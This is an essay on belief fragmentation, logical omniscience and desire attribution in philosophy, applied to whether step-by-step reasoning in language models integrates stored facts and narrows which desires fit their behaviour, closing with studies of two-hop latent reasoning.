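# Whether longer reasoning unifies an AI model's beliefs and settles what it wants

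## Belief fragments, logical omniscience and desires inferred from action

An agent can have two pieces of information and act as though it lacked one of them. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Andy Egan describes a friend from graduate school who was watching a movie during a thunderstorm when the power failed. The friend went upstairs to check email and tried to turn on the computer, despite already knowing that computers need electricity and that a power cut affects the whole house.

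Egan calls this a failure to bring information to bear, as distinct from ignorance. Philosophers have studied such lapses for decades, mostly in people, but the topic now also matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from enormous quantities of text how to continue it. Some of these models write out long chains of steps before they answer. A moment's thought would have kept Egan's friend downstairs, so written reasoning might also bring a model's scattered beliefs together, and perhaps make it easier to say what the model wants. Both possibilities depend on what it is to believe or want something.

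### Belief as a set of possible worlds

Robert Stalnaker's book *Inquiry* (1984) gives one influential account of belief. A possible world is a complete way things might be, and an agent's belief state at any moment is the set of worlds it has not ruled out. Believing that the power is out means having ruled out every world where the power is on.

As Jason Stanley explains in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, Stalnaker held that beliefs matter to action because they separate one possibility from another. Two agents could therefore believe the same things while storing them in completely different forms, which makes his account convenient for comparing people with machines.

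An agent with belief state B believes P exactly when B lies inside [P], the set of worlds in which P is true. If P entails Q, no world makes P true and Q false, so [P] lies inside [Q]. An agent that believes P therefore already believes Q, however long the proof from P to Q may be. The same holds when the agent learned its premises on separate occasions, because if B lies inside both [P] and [if P then Q], it also lies inside [Q]. A logical truth holds in every world, so every agent believes it.

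An agent like this is logically omniscient, meaning it believes every logical truth and everything that follows from its beliefs. Real agents fall far short of this. In *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Tang (2023) give the example of first-year arithmetic students, who can accept the Peano axioms (the standard starting points of arithmetic) without believing Fermat's Last Theorem, which plausibly follows from them.

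Replacing all-or-nothing belief with probabilities does not solve the problem of logical omniscience. Coherent probabilities never make a statement more probable than something it entails, and Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo (2021) show in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* that this rule applies even to entailments that are not obvious. Suppose A1 obviously entails A2, A2 obviously entails A3, and so on up to An. Each statement can be no more probable than the next, so A1 can be no more probable than An. Many proofs have this form, yet their conclusions are not obvious. Dropping the rule altogether goes too far, since it would let a sensible person think "sunny and windy" more likely than "sunny".

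The label "logical omniscience" covers two human failings that *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* treats as separate problems: not knowing a logical truth, and not drawing a conclusion from what one already believes. Stalnaker argued that ignorance of logical truths is really ignorance about words. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, illustrates this with someone who has never learned what "dodecahedron" means and says they don't know whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces. The fact this person is missing is contingent, because the word could have meant something else.

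That treatment has trouble with conclusions a person has not drawn, as Stalnaker saw. A student can know of each axiom sentence in a logical system that it is true, and know that the rules lead only from truths to truths. If the student's beliefs were closed under entailment, the student would then know of every theorem that it is true, and no student does. Schwarz gives a chess example that involves no unfamiliar words. Schwarz, a poor player by his own account, makes a move that allows checkmate two moves later. A friend could explain the mistake by going through the possible replies one at a time, and none of them would be news to him. He had all the information but had not put it together, like Egan's friend at the top of the stairs.

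### Beliefs in pieces

The best-known description of such a condition is in David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), which uses his own beliefs as the example. He once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran more or less east-west, that the nearby railroad ran more or less north-south, and that the two were more or less parallel. By "more or less" he meant within 20 degrees. The three beliefs could not all be true, because a line within 20 degrees of east-west and a line within 20 degrees of north-south must differ by at least 50. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, yet Lewis did not believe everything. He explained this by saying that his beliefs had broken into overlapping fragments, and that different fragments came into action in different situations. One contained the direction of the street, another contained the direction of the railroad, and both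 contained the belief that the two were parallel, but no fragment contained all three beliefs.

Egan describes the behavior that would go with this. When his version of Lewis is walking along Nassau Street and is asked which way is north, he points across the street. On the train, he points along the tracks. To get from the street to the tracks or back, he always walks off at right angles. Egan thinks that describing this man with a single contradictory belief state gets his behavior wrong, because he acts like someone who has two ordinary maps and consults one at a time, never like someone who takes Princeton to be geometrically impossible.

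Joining belief fragments can replace beliefs as well as pool them. When Lewis noticed that his three old beliefs conflicted, he gave up two of them and concluded that the street and the railroad both run roughly northeast-southwest, a direction that neither fragment had contained.

Stalnaker's 1984 version ties fragments to dispositions. One belief state may explain how a person tends to act in one kind of context, or for one kind of action, while a different state explains how they tend to act elsewhere. He adds that the person need not be wavering, since both states can be stable and present at the same time. Egan borrows Stalnaker's example of a shrewd chess player to show that both can guide behaviour at once. The player plays an expert game while sincerely giving terrible advice to the classmates playing beside him. Such a person need not be irrational in any particular action, since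 each action can aim at something the person wants and follow a coherent picture of the world, even though no single picture guides them all. Elga and Rayo turn this into a decision theory, in which an "access table" pairs each kind of situation with the probabilities the agent acts on there.

A belief fragment is a body of information that guides an agent in some situations and not in others. Fragments block the proof of logical omniscience at the step that combines premises. Bjerring and Tang imagine an agent with one fragment that includes the fact that it is raining and another that includes the fact that rain will cancel AC Milan's game. The agent holds both beliefs, but neither fragment's set of worlds lies inside both, so the agent need not believe that the game is off.

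They also think that fragmentation doesn't avoid logical omniscience in the end. Each fragment is still a set of possible worlds, so the agent believes every logical consequence of what it believes within that fragment. If one fragment contains every premise of a difficult proof and every rule it needs, the first derived line is true in every world of that fragment, so the second is too, and so on to the conclusion, which the agent must already believe. A defender can insist that the premises are always scattered across fragments, but that is hard to believe of someone working with all the axioms in view. Schwarz raises a related problem. People can often combine two or three facts and act on the result, but fail with seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this.

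*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* argues that a system can fail to use information it stores because of how it processes that information. Its example is a machine, invented by Stalnaker, that takes in two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together these signals determine whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine can't use that fact until somebody adds a third component that takes both signals as input. Stalnaker used the machine to support fragmentation. On the paper's reading, the information was never divided into separate belief states, and the machine only lacked a processing step. The disagreement matters in practice for any system that reasons, because longer reasoning might either retrieve a fact that was out of reach or combine facts that were all within reach, and an observer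 would see a correct answer after a pause in both cases.

### Desires read off from action

The most widely held theory of desire also defines wanting by what an agent is disposed to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) begins with the simplest version, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. Janet can want a yellow mango while sitting at home without one, because she would get one if it were less trouble. Tics are a counterexample to this version. A woman who tends to stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter, so the simple theory implies that she wants to.

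The usual repair adds belief to the account, so that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one *believes* is likely to bring it about. The woman has no such disposition, since she would avoid a drink if she were told it would make her stutter. Michael Smith, whose papers on the subject include *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), gave this view one of its clearest statements. Stalnaker gives a similar view in *Inquiry*, where an agent wants something when it is inclined toward actions that would generally bring that thing about if its beliefs were true.

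The action-based theory, on which wanting something means being disposed to do what you believe will bring it about, faces objections. Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, gets nervous, and serves in just that way. He has the belief and the disposition but does not want to double-fault. Other philosophers argue that judging an action good can move a person without any desire, and a wish never to have been born seems to lead to no action. Rival theories build desire out of pleasure, attention, learning or judgments of goodness. The action-based theory is practical for language models because their choices are easy to collect in large numbers, though it is disputed whether a model has desires in any full sense.

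### Why an action fixes neither belief nor desire

Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other. A desire shows in how an agent acts given its beliefs, and a belief shows in how it acts given its desires. Actions therefore constrain beliefs and desires only jointly, so changing one attribution can offset a change in the other. This is called holism. For example, someone who walks upstairs to a computer may want to read email and believe the computer works, or may believe it is probably dead and want to make sure.

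Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had models decide, among other things, whether a patient should be tested for chronic kidney disease. Let p be the probability the model gives to disease, m the loss it assigns to missing a case, and f the loss it assigns to a needless test. An agent that minimizes expected loss orders the test when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × f, or equivalently when m/f is greater than (1 − p)/p. If it orders the test when p is 0.4, it must care more than 1.5 times as much about a missed case as about a needless test. If p is 0.2, it must care more than 4 times as much. The decision alone therefore can't show whether the agent thought disease unlikely but cared a lot about missing a case, or thought disease more likely and cared less about missing it.

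More evidence can narrow this down. Smolin and Wilder asked a range of models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases, and did so in three settings: the kidney patients, transcripts of the party game Werewolf (is this player secretly the werewolf?), and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, sometimes with the payoffs stated. They then tried to explain all the answers about a case with one hidden number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief. They required a higher belief to always push a given choice in the same direction, because without such a limit a single number can encode any behavior. For the most capable models, the number inferred from one set of answers ranked the remaining answers correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models did much worse. So a good model's belief about one yes-or-no matter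 can be pinned down fairly well, provided one can question the model repeatedly and ask it directly for probabilities, which isn't possible with only a record of its choices.

Fragmented belief makes the problem worse by adding a third unknown, namely which fragment was active. Say a model orders the test when the request has one wording and declines when it has another. Perhaps it always treats a missed case as twice as bad as a needless test, but estimates the probability of disease at 0.4 under the first wording and 0.2 under the second. Or perhaps its estimate is 0.3 both times, but it treats a missed case as three times as bad under the first wording and only twice as bad under the second. Both explanations fit its choices. Elga and Rayo allow for mixtures of the two, since a fuller access table could list separate values as well as separate probabilities for each situation.

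Egan warns that if a theorist may assign a new belief state to every slightly different circumstance, some set of fragments will "explain" any behavior, and the explanation becomes a list of what the agent did. He wants some possible behavior to count against the claim that a subject acts on beliefs and desires. Elga and Rayo recommend dividing situations finely enough to capture the agent's sensible dispositions but coarsely enough to keep the description systematic. That is reasonable advice, but it gives no rule for the kidney case, because a change of wording can separate two sets of values as reasonably as it separates two fragments of belief.

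### Reasoning models, and two claims about them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, often at great length, before it gives a final answer. These steps make up the reasoning trace. Each new part of the trace depends on the text before it, so a fact the model wrote down early can affect what it does later. The reasoning budget is the amount of reasoning a user allows or requests, for instance through an effort setting or a length cap. Budget and trace length often differ, since a model with a large budget may stop after a few lines. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, then split it into several continuations from the same point and asked each one separately what it believed. The model's beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned, so they think it is sometimes useful to distinguish what a model believes in general from what it believes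 in the middle of a particular train of thought.

Movement of that kind could support two different conclusions. One is integration, the claim that longer reasoning brings separate belief fragments to bear on one decision. The other is stabilization, the claim that longer reasoning narrows the set of desires that fit an agent's behavior. Replacing one desire with another is not stabilization unless fewer desires then fit the behavior equally well.

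Integration can occur without stabilization, as the blackout example shows. Suppose Egan's friend pauses on the sofa, connects the dead television with the dead computer, and stays put. The friend has now used both facts in one decision, so integration has succeeded, but the friend's behavior has become less informative about what the friend wants. Going upstairs to switch on the computer was good evidence of wanting to read email. Staying on the sofa is equally consistent with wanting to read email, since the computer won't turn on, and with not caring about email at all. An observer would have to wait for another choice to tell which is true, such as whether the friend reaches for a charged phone.

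## How a train of thought can join belief fragments

Elga and Rayo designed their decision theory for people who have not yet thought something through. In their opening example, Professor Moriarty threatens to set off a bomb unless John Watson answers a difficult logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a nearby note. Watson may obviously read it, and doing so takes only a tiny effort.

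Standard decision theory can't explain why, because it assumes coherent probabilities. Those would make Watson logically omniscient, so he would already be certain of the answer and would gain nothing by reaching for the note.

### Why one set of probabilities is not enough

Letting Watson's probabilities break the rules would be the simplest repair, but a single set of probabilities can't respect every obvious entailment and ignore the rest, as the chain of statements from A1 to An showed. If Watson gives some axioms a probability of 0.9 and a theorem nine obvious steps away 0.1, his probability has to fall by more than 0.08 in at least one step, so he considers some statement more likely than something that obviously follows from it.

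In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed that an entailment constrains a person only if they recognize it. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, object that his proposal doesn't require anyone to recognize even the most trivial entailment, so it leaves out the logical ability that ordinary people have.

Incoherent probabilities also cause trouble for decisions. Elga and Rayo imagine someone who must press a piano key with the left hand and could use the ring finger. "Use the second finger from the left" and "use the fourth finger from the right" describe the same act, but incoherent probabilities can give them different expected values. A theorist would then need a principled way to choose between the descriptions.

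### The access table

Elga and Rayo's solution is to give Watson several probability functions, each coherent. They motivate this with a crossword clue that asks for an English word made of four blanks followed by MT. Two people try to solve it, and both know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. One fills in DREA at once, and the other leaves the blanks empty. A list of what each person knows won't explain the difference, because the lists are the same. An access table can, because it has a separate row for each kind of situation, or choice condition. The relevant part of the stuck solver's table looks like this.

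| Choice condition | Probability that "dreamt" is an English word spelled D-R-E-A-M-T |
|---|---|
| Working on the clue, with "dreamt" in mind | High |
| Working on the clue, without "dreamt" in mind | Low |

On Elga and Rayo's account, the man still believes that "dreamt" ends in MT despite the low entry. They attribute a belief to someone when the whole table, rather than a single row, predicts enough of the behavior that normally goes with it. He would spell "dreamt" correctly in an essay and would say yes if asked whether it ends in MT.

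The conditions in the left-hand column matter as much as the probabilities. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a witness to a crime who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of lineups but helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless one. A second witness picks beardless men but helps draw bearded ones. "Confused about the beard" describes both equally well, although they would behave differently in every lineup. To tell them apart, a description must link each piece of information to the situation in which the witness uses it.

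Under the theory's Fragmented Choice Rule, a person in choice condition c should do whatever has the highest expected utility according to the probabilities listed for c. This is standard expected utility maximization if the person's table has only one row.

Elga and Rayo use attention to bring logic into the table. They call a sentence salient when a person has it in the front of their mind, and they assume that only finitely many sentences are salient at once. They also note that a sentence could have meant something else. In some possible worlds people use "and" differently, so "it is sunny and windy" is true there while "it is sunny" is false. Knowing how "and" works means ruling those worlds out, which a person can do for some sentences and not for others. For anyone who understands "and", "or" and "not", Elga and Rayo require that these words behave normally in each row when they are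 applied to the salient sentences.

A person who has in mind only "it is sunny" and, as a single unit, "it is windy and rainy" must see that the two together entail "it is windy and rainy". They need not yet see that this entails "it is rainy", because they are not attending to "it is rainy" separately. (A referee pointed out that a real person probably would be.) Logical competence then belongs to the table as a whole, since every obvious step appears in some row but no row need contain them all. Elga and Rayo apply this to Gottlob Frege, who understood his system of logic perfectly well but didn't know that it was inconsistent. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him about one instance of one of his axioms, and once Frege attended to that instance, the contradiction was plain.

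### Watson's bet, step by step

A second rule, Fragmented Inference, describes thinking. Whenever the agent enters a new choice condition, every row of the table conditionalizes on the logical information that is obvious there, so that information becomes available everywhere. Conditionalizing on information means discarding the worlds where it is false and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1.

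Elga and Rayo illustrate the rule with another of Moriarty's plots. An associate offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means "it is sunny", W means "it is windy", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or":

((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W))

The sentence is a contradiction, but nobody could fairly expect Watson to see that at a glance. If he thinks it is true with probability p, his expected gain from the bet is £100 × p − £5, so he should accept whenever p is above 0.05.

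An appendix to the paper gives a way to choose the starting value, p. It sets Watson's initial probabilities as though a separate fair coin toss had decided whether each sentence, simple or complex, was true, then rules out the worlds that conflict with whatever is obvious to him. If only the whole sentence is salient, p is 1/2 and the bet looks worth £45. If four sentences are salient but don't include all the parts of the whole sentence, p is at least 1/16, which still makes the bet attractive.

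Watson decides to think first. Elga and Rayo spell out the first two steps below, and the others continue in the same way.

| Step | Watson attends to | What he can now conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S; ¬W | S & ¬W is true exactly when S and ¬W both are |
| 2 | S & ¬W; S | The left half, (S & ¬W) ∨ S, is true exactly when S is |
| 3 | S; W | W & S and S & W are each true exactly when S and W both are |
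| 4 | S & W; W | (S & W) ∨ W is true exactly when W is |
| 5 | W & S | ¬(W & S) is true exactly when W & S is not |
| 6 | ¬(W & S); (S & W) ∨ W | The right half is true exactly when W is true and S is not |
| 7 | The left half; the right half | The whole sentence would need S to be both true and false |

After step 7, the sentence has probability 0 in every row. Taking the bet is now worth −£5 and refusing it is worth £0, so Watson refuses.

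With the fair-coin probabilities, p stays at 1/2 through the first six steps, because nothing connects the whole sentence to its parts until step 7. If Watson instead works from the outside in, starting with the two halves, p drops to 1/4 and then 1/8, rises to 9/32 over the next two steps, and is still 3/16 with one step to go. In either order, the bet looks favorable until the last step. If Watson stops after six steps, he accepts it, as he would have without thinking at all.

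### Deciding what to think about

Watson could also mull the sentence over before accepting or refusing the bet, and Elga and Rayo evaluate this option by the same rule. Suppose he expects that working through the sentence would tell him for certain whether it is true. He would then pay only for a winning bet, so his expected gain would be £95 × p instead of £100 × p − £5. Thinking is therefore worth £5 × (1 − p), the stake multiplied by the chance that he would have lost it, which is £2.50 at p = 1/2. If his time is worth more than that, he does better by his own estimate to take the bet at once, even though it is in fact certain to lose him £5. In the bomb example, even a small chance of running past noon outweighs anything that a few seconds of thought could gain him.

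Elga and Rayo apply the rule to individual steps too. Midway through, Watson could attend to a part of the sentence he hasn't looked at, return to one he has, or enjoy a childhood memory. If he thinks a new part is likely to bring an insight and he cares enough about money, attending to it has the highest expected utility. But in the table above, none of the first six steps changes what he should do about the bet, so he has a reason to begin only if he values those steps for where they might lead.

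The access table must be the theorist's description of Watson rather than sums he does himself, because the options being compared include attending to sentences that he doesn't yet have in mind. But deciding whether to think can itself take thought, and so can deciding whether to deliberate about that. The economist Barton Lipman addressed this problem in a 1991 paper, "How to Decide How to Decide How to...". Elga and Rayo accept that at some point a person must simply pick something, and they leave the problem open.

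Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"*, points out a kind of mistake that the choice rule misses. Egan is working on the comments and has forgotten a promise to pick the children up from school. Carrying on maximizes expected utility given the information he is using, so under the rule he is acting rationally, but he ought to be using other information. He raises the same worry about values, as when someone choosing cake considers taste and ignores health. The option of stopping to think doesn't obviously help, because Egan would have to choose it with the same probabilities. Watson could see that the sentence was complicated, but a row that lacks the promise may contain no hint that Egan has forgotten anything.

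### Memory and conflicting facts

Fragmented Inference describes an agent with a perfect memory, so Watson still has at step 7 whatever he worked out at step 1. The example depends heavily on this because the proof needs all seven steps. If he forgets what he learned at any step, there are again worlds in which the sentence is true. With the fair-coin probabilities, p then returns to at least 1/8, and the bet looks worth £7.50 or more. Elga and Rayo describe the assumption as a simplification and think the model could do without it.

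Dropping it might help with Schwarz's complaint that people can act on two or three facts together but not on seven or eight. If Watson could keep only three results in mind, he would understand every step and still lose his money. But the limit of three would have to come from psychology, because the decision theory doesn't imply it.

Egan questions a different part of the rule, the updating of every row. He asks why a logical point that someone works out must become available in every situation they might ever face. Watson's refusal depends only on the row he is in at the time, so Egan suggests treating the wider spread as a separate achievement that comes in degrees. Elga and Rayo themselves say that a more general model would probably not update every row. Updating only the current row is enough for integration, which concerns a single decision. It is also the only kind of updating available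 to a language model whose stored knowledge stays fixed and whose reasoning trace disappears after each answer.

The rule also spreads only logical information, and this further limit matters more for joining fragments. If Lewis had reasoned this way about Princeton, he would have become better at drawing conclusions from the facts already in each row, but the direction of the railroad would not have moved from one row to another. That would have required a condition in which he had both the street and the railroad in mind, and the theory does not determine which probabilities belong in such a row. Conditionalizing can't supply them when the fragments flatly conflict, because an agent can't conditionalize on something it gives probability 0. Elga and Rayo assume that no row gives probability 0 to obvious logical information, but a similar assumption about ordinary facts would fail for anyone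 who is certain of one thing on the street and of its opposite on the train.

The theory explains precisely how a chain of steps can apply logic to a decision. Its account is much less complete on how a person combines facts learned on separate occasions, or on which facts to give up when they conflict.

### Is the trouble really in the fragments?

Schwarz thinks the main difficulty is retrieval. He once explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of 3. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b), and 9a is always divisible by 3. She could not have pointed to any step as something she hadn't known. In his view, people store information in many formats, and a task may need a format that is hard to produce from the others, or the relevant part of memory may be badly indexed.

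Elga and Rayo give a good example of this. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized reverse phone books, which list the usual entries by number instead of by name. A hacker with a number could look up its owner, call, and use the name to win the person's trust. The ordinary book held the same information, but finding a name from a number meant searching hundreds of pages. An access table can record that the hacker has the name for one purpose and not for another. It doesn't show how hard it would be to make it available for the other, and so whether another hour of searching would help.

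Elga and Rayo deliberately leave out the machinery. They borrow an analogy from Rohit Parikh, who compares accessible information to a book that a shop promises to send quickly. The customer needn't care whether the shop keeps copies in a warehouse or prints one for each order. An access table lists what a person can use promptly, whatever machinery is behind it, so the same table could describe creatures with very different minds. This is a reasonable defense if the aim is to predict choices, but less satisfying if the aim is to know what extra thinking will achieve, because that depends on the machinery. Schwarz would also like a theory that doesn't assume one design of mind, but thinks such a theory may not exist.

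Bjerring and Tang object that each fragment is still logically omniscient about its own contents, and they make the same objection to the rows of the access table. It applies whenever a row contains some premises together with a general rule of inference, such as the rule that, for any sentences A and B, if "A" and "if A then B" are true, then "B" is true.

Elga and Rayo's formal model avoids this by never putting the general rule in a row. A row contains only the instances that involve salient sentences, so its logic extends only one layer above whatever the person has in mind. But first-year logic students learn rules in their general form, and Bjerring and Tang think it arbitrary to deny them that knowledge just because it causes trouble for a model. They also doubt that limits on attention can explain why the logic stops there. If someone is attending to two sentences, their conjunction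 and the rule for "and", it is hard to see why they couldn't also attend to a slightly longer conjunction of the same sentences.

Splitting premises and rules across ever smaller fragments would also block the objection, but Bjerring and Tang reply that nothing would then guarantee even the simplest inference. Someone could know, within a single fragment, both that Rome is hot and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, and still not conclude that it has many fountains.

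Elga and Rayo's treatment of belief as a pattern across the whole table offers a better reply. Frege believed that every concept has an extension, meaning a set of the things that fall under it, although no row of his table needs to give that claim a high probability. Similarly, a student could count as knowing a general rule because she states it when asked and applies it to each instance that comes up, even if no row rules out every world in which the rule fails. Bjerring and Tang consider a similar idea and object that it needs an account of how fragments combine, and that it doesn't show that a student couldn't *also* have the general rule in one row. Both objections seem right. The reply lets the theory describe a student who knows logic, but only if she never has the general rule in a single row, which is the most straightforward way to know it.

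Even the limited logic that the model requires is a lot to ask of people. Elga and Rayo credit the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci with an example about a poker player who is thinking about whether the next card will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. The probability of an ace is 4/52, of a heart 13/52 and of the ace of hearts 1/52, so the model requires the player to give "an ace or a heart" a probability of exactly 16/52. Someone who got this wrong in the middle of a game would hardly be irrational. Egan says that everyone he knows would fail the test, including some accomplished logicians, and he would prefer a standard that people can meet to varying degrees.

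In *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, Andrea Onofri proposes explaining cases like these without fragments. He describes a simple machine that receives two formulas and rewrites the first according to a rule of inference. If it reaches the second formula within a time limit, it reports that the first entails the second. Otherwise it halts without a report. The machine might report that A entails B and that B entails C, yet run out of time when given A and C. It has a rule and a time limit, but nothing resembling a set of separate belief states.

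Onofri extends the idea to Lewis. On the fragmentation account, the fragment with Lewis's belief about the direction of Nassau Street already contained the conclusion that the railroad does not run north-south. So there should be some situation in which he acts on that conclusion, for example by agreeing when someone says it aloud. Onofri replies that there need not be one, because Lewis may not have done the reasoning needed to use the conclusion, even though it was implicit in what he believed.

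This approach has the advantage of making thinking time matter, but Onofri acknowledges that it is a program and not yet a theory. It needs a general principle that links what a system can use to what it believes. It also needs evidence about how human minds process information, because we can't stipulate how they work as we can for an imaginary machine.

The two approaches may suit different failures. A stuck crossword solver who hears "dreamt" has his answer immediately, which suggests that he knew the word but failed to recall it. A student who is told the conclusion of a long proof still has to work through the lines to see why it follows. Elga and Rayo can describe her as having to attend to each line in turn, but the steps already explain the delay, so the separate rows add little. A reminder and extra time are therefore different kinds of help, and an experiment that offers only one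 can't show which failure it repaired.

### Rival accounts of reasoning

Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, focus on the reasoning itself. If you believe that it is raining and that it rains only if the streets are wet, you can answer at once when somebody asks whether the streets are wet. If the explanation were that you already believe every conclusion within a few easy steps of your beliefs, you would believe every logical consequence of what you started with, because easy steps chain together for beliefs as they do for probabilities.

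They propose instead that you didn't have the belief until the question prompted you to infer it. Being competent means being *able* to move from one belief state to another that contains the conclusion, using some set of rules and at most n steps. A larger n represents an agent with more resources. Limits like those Schwarz describes could naturally be built into n, although he counts facts and n is a number of rule applications. Skipper and Bjerring extend the approach to degrees of belief, and Dogramaci, in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, also looks for norms that govern reasoning as a process. Elga and Rayo call the approach a salient alternative to their own and think their theory could be adapted to supply some of the rules this approach needs.

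The crossword is harder for this kind of account. The stuck solver believes that "dreamt" is an English word ending in MT, and it takes only one trivial step to conclude that some English word ends in MT. If only the easy steps mattered, he would answer immediately. Something else has to explain why he doesn't start from his belief about "dreamt", and fragments or poor retrieval would do so.

Seth Yalcin and Daniel Hoek keep the idea of separate belief states but tie each one to a question. A question divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each answer, and a person believes things relative to particular questions. The solver could then have an answer to "Is 'dreamt' a word ending in MT?" but none to "Which words end in MT?". On this view, a train of thought would move from one question to another. Elga and Rayo see this work as developing the same suggestion by Stalnaker that inspired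 theirs. *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Hawke, Özgün and Berto, 2019) combines the two ideas in a logic of knowledge that uses both the topic of a sentence and the fragmentation of what a person knows.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) gives a standard for how good an agent's probabilities should eventually become if it keeps thinking, which none of these theories does. It describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them each day while a separate process slowly produces proofs. The algorithm treats its probabilities as prices, so a ticket that pays a dollar if a sentence is true costs 60 cents when the sentence has probability 0.6. It sets the prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

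Suppose the market kept pricing "A and B" well above "A" forever, for pairs of sentences that a trader could easily find. The trader could keep selling tickets on "A and B" and buying tickets on "A", and its profits would grow without limit. So this mispricing must eventually disappear. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in the limit the prices form a coherent probability distribution that gives every provable sentence probability 1. They also prove that if a fast program can list a series of theorems, their prices approach 1 about as quickly as the program lists them, even when the proofs take far longer to find.

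These results concern the long run. The prices may be incoherent on any particular day, and the theorems do not specify when a particular sentence will have a sensible price. The algorithm is also far too slow to use in practice. An agent that met this standard could still accept Moriarty's bet today, because the £5 loss is limited and the standard rules out only mistakes that a trader could exploit for unlimited profit.

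## What step-by-step reasoning does to facts stored in a language model

Elga and Rayo deliberately left out the mechanism behind an access table. Researchers can examine some of it in language models by choosing which facts a model learns, switching its written reasoning on or off, and seeing which questions it can then answer.

### One pass through the network

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. To choose each token, it sends the text so far through a fixed stack of layers (32 in the small model Llama 3 8B). Each layer transforms the numbers that represent the text, and the last layer's output determines the next token. The model adds that token to the text and starts again at the first layer. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that control what each layer does. A stored fact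 has no effect until something in the text or in an earlier layer's output activates it.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) discusses the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it takes two facts. A model that must reply at once has to get from the song to John Lennon, and from Lennon to Yoko Ono, in a single pass through its layers. Earlier research suggests that models keep each fact mostly in a few neighboring layers. If the fact about the song sits around layer 10 and the fact about the marriage around layer 20, one pass can use both. If the positions are reversed, the model identifies Lennon at layer 20, after it has passed the layer that stores the fact about his marriage.

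Writing a step down removes this constraint. Once the model has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the name is available to the next pass from the first layer onward, so it no longer matters which layers store the fact about the marriage.

The order in which facts are stored across layers can't be the whole explanation. If facts were stored in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, and a model that knew both facts should correctly answer about half of all two-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps. Balesni and colleagues found cases where models did far worse.

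### Combining facts the model already has

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested whether models do both lookups internally. They used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and checked whether the description made a model's internal state recall Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt never names, and whether strengthening that recall led the model to make better use of what it knew about him. For some kinds of relation, they found signs of both lookups in more than 80 percent of prompts. On average, though, the evidence was substantial only for the first lookup, and larger models were better at the first but not the second.

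A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't show that the model worked through both steps. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) points out that a model can get such a question right because some words in it often appear near the answer in training text. For example, it might name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born without working out the year.

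Balesni and colleagues ruled out such shortcuts by inventing the facts. They wrote 693 trios, each linking a fictional person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. One trio says that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. They then trained four existing models further on these facts, with 30 phrasings of each question. For 450 trios, the training also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without the intermediate step, so the models could learn the task. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts.

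The four models were tested on two-hop questions about those 243 trios. All of them had learned the separate facts perfectly, and they answered the two-hop questions well when they wrote down the spouse's name first. When they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure probabilities, the right city was about as likely when answering directly as a city from a random other question.

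They also tried two ways to help the models. In Llama 3 8B, they trained the first fact of each trio into the lower layers and the second into higher ones, so that the model would look them up in the right order. They also tried rewarding the model for representing the spouse's name at layer 10. Neither change worked. They hypothesize that training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches a model to *produce* the name Hay, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to respond to the name when it *reads* it. The internal state that leads to saying a name may be useless for looking up facts about it. Once the model writes the name, it can read it as input.

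*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) reaches a matching result through a mathematical analysis of how training changes a model. A model that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" separately can't go directly from A to C, though it may learn to if both steps appear in one training sequence. Similarly, Balesni and colleagues found that their models sometimes answered directly when the two facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt.

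Another of their experiments shows that the failure is only partial. They taught Llama 3 8B invented facts, such as a fictional person's favorite programming language, and then asked questions that combined these with real facts, such as who created that language. The model had learned nearly all the invented facts and could answer about 65 percent of the questions about the real ones. Without writing out any reasoning, it answered roughly 20 percent of the combined questions, about a third of what it would have scored if it had always combined the two facts when it knew both.

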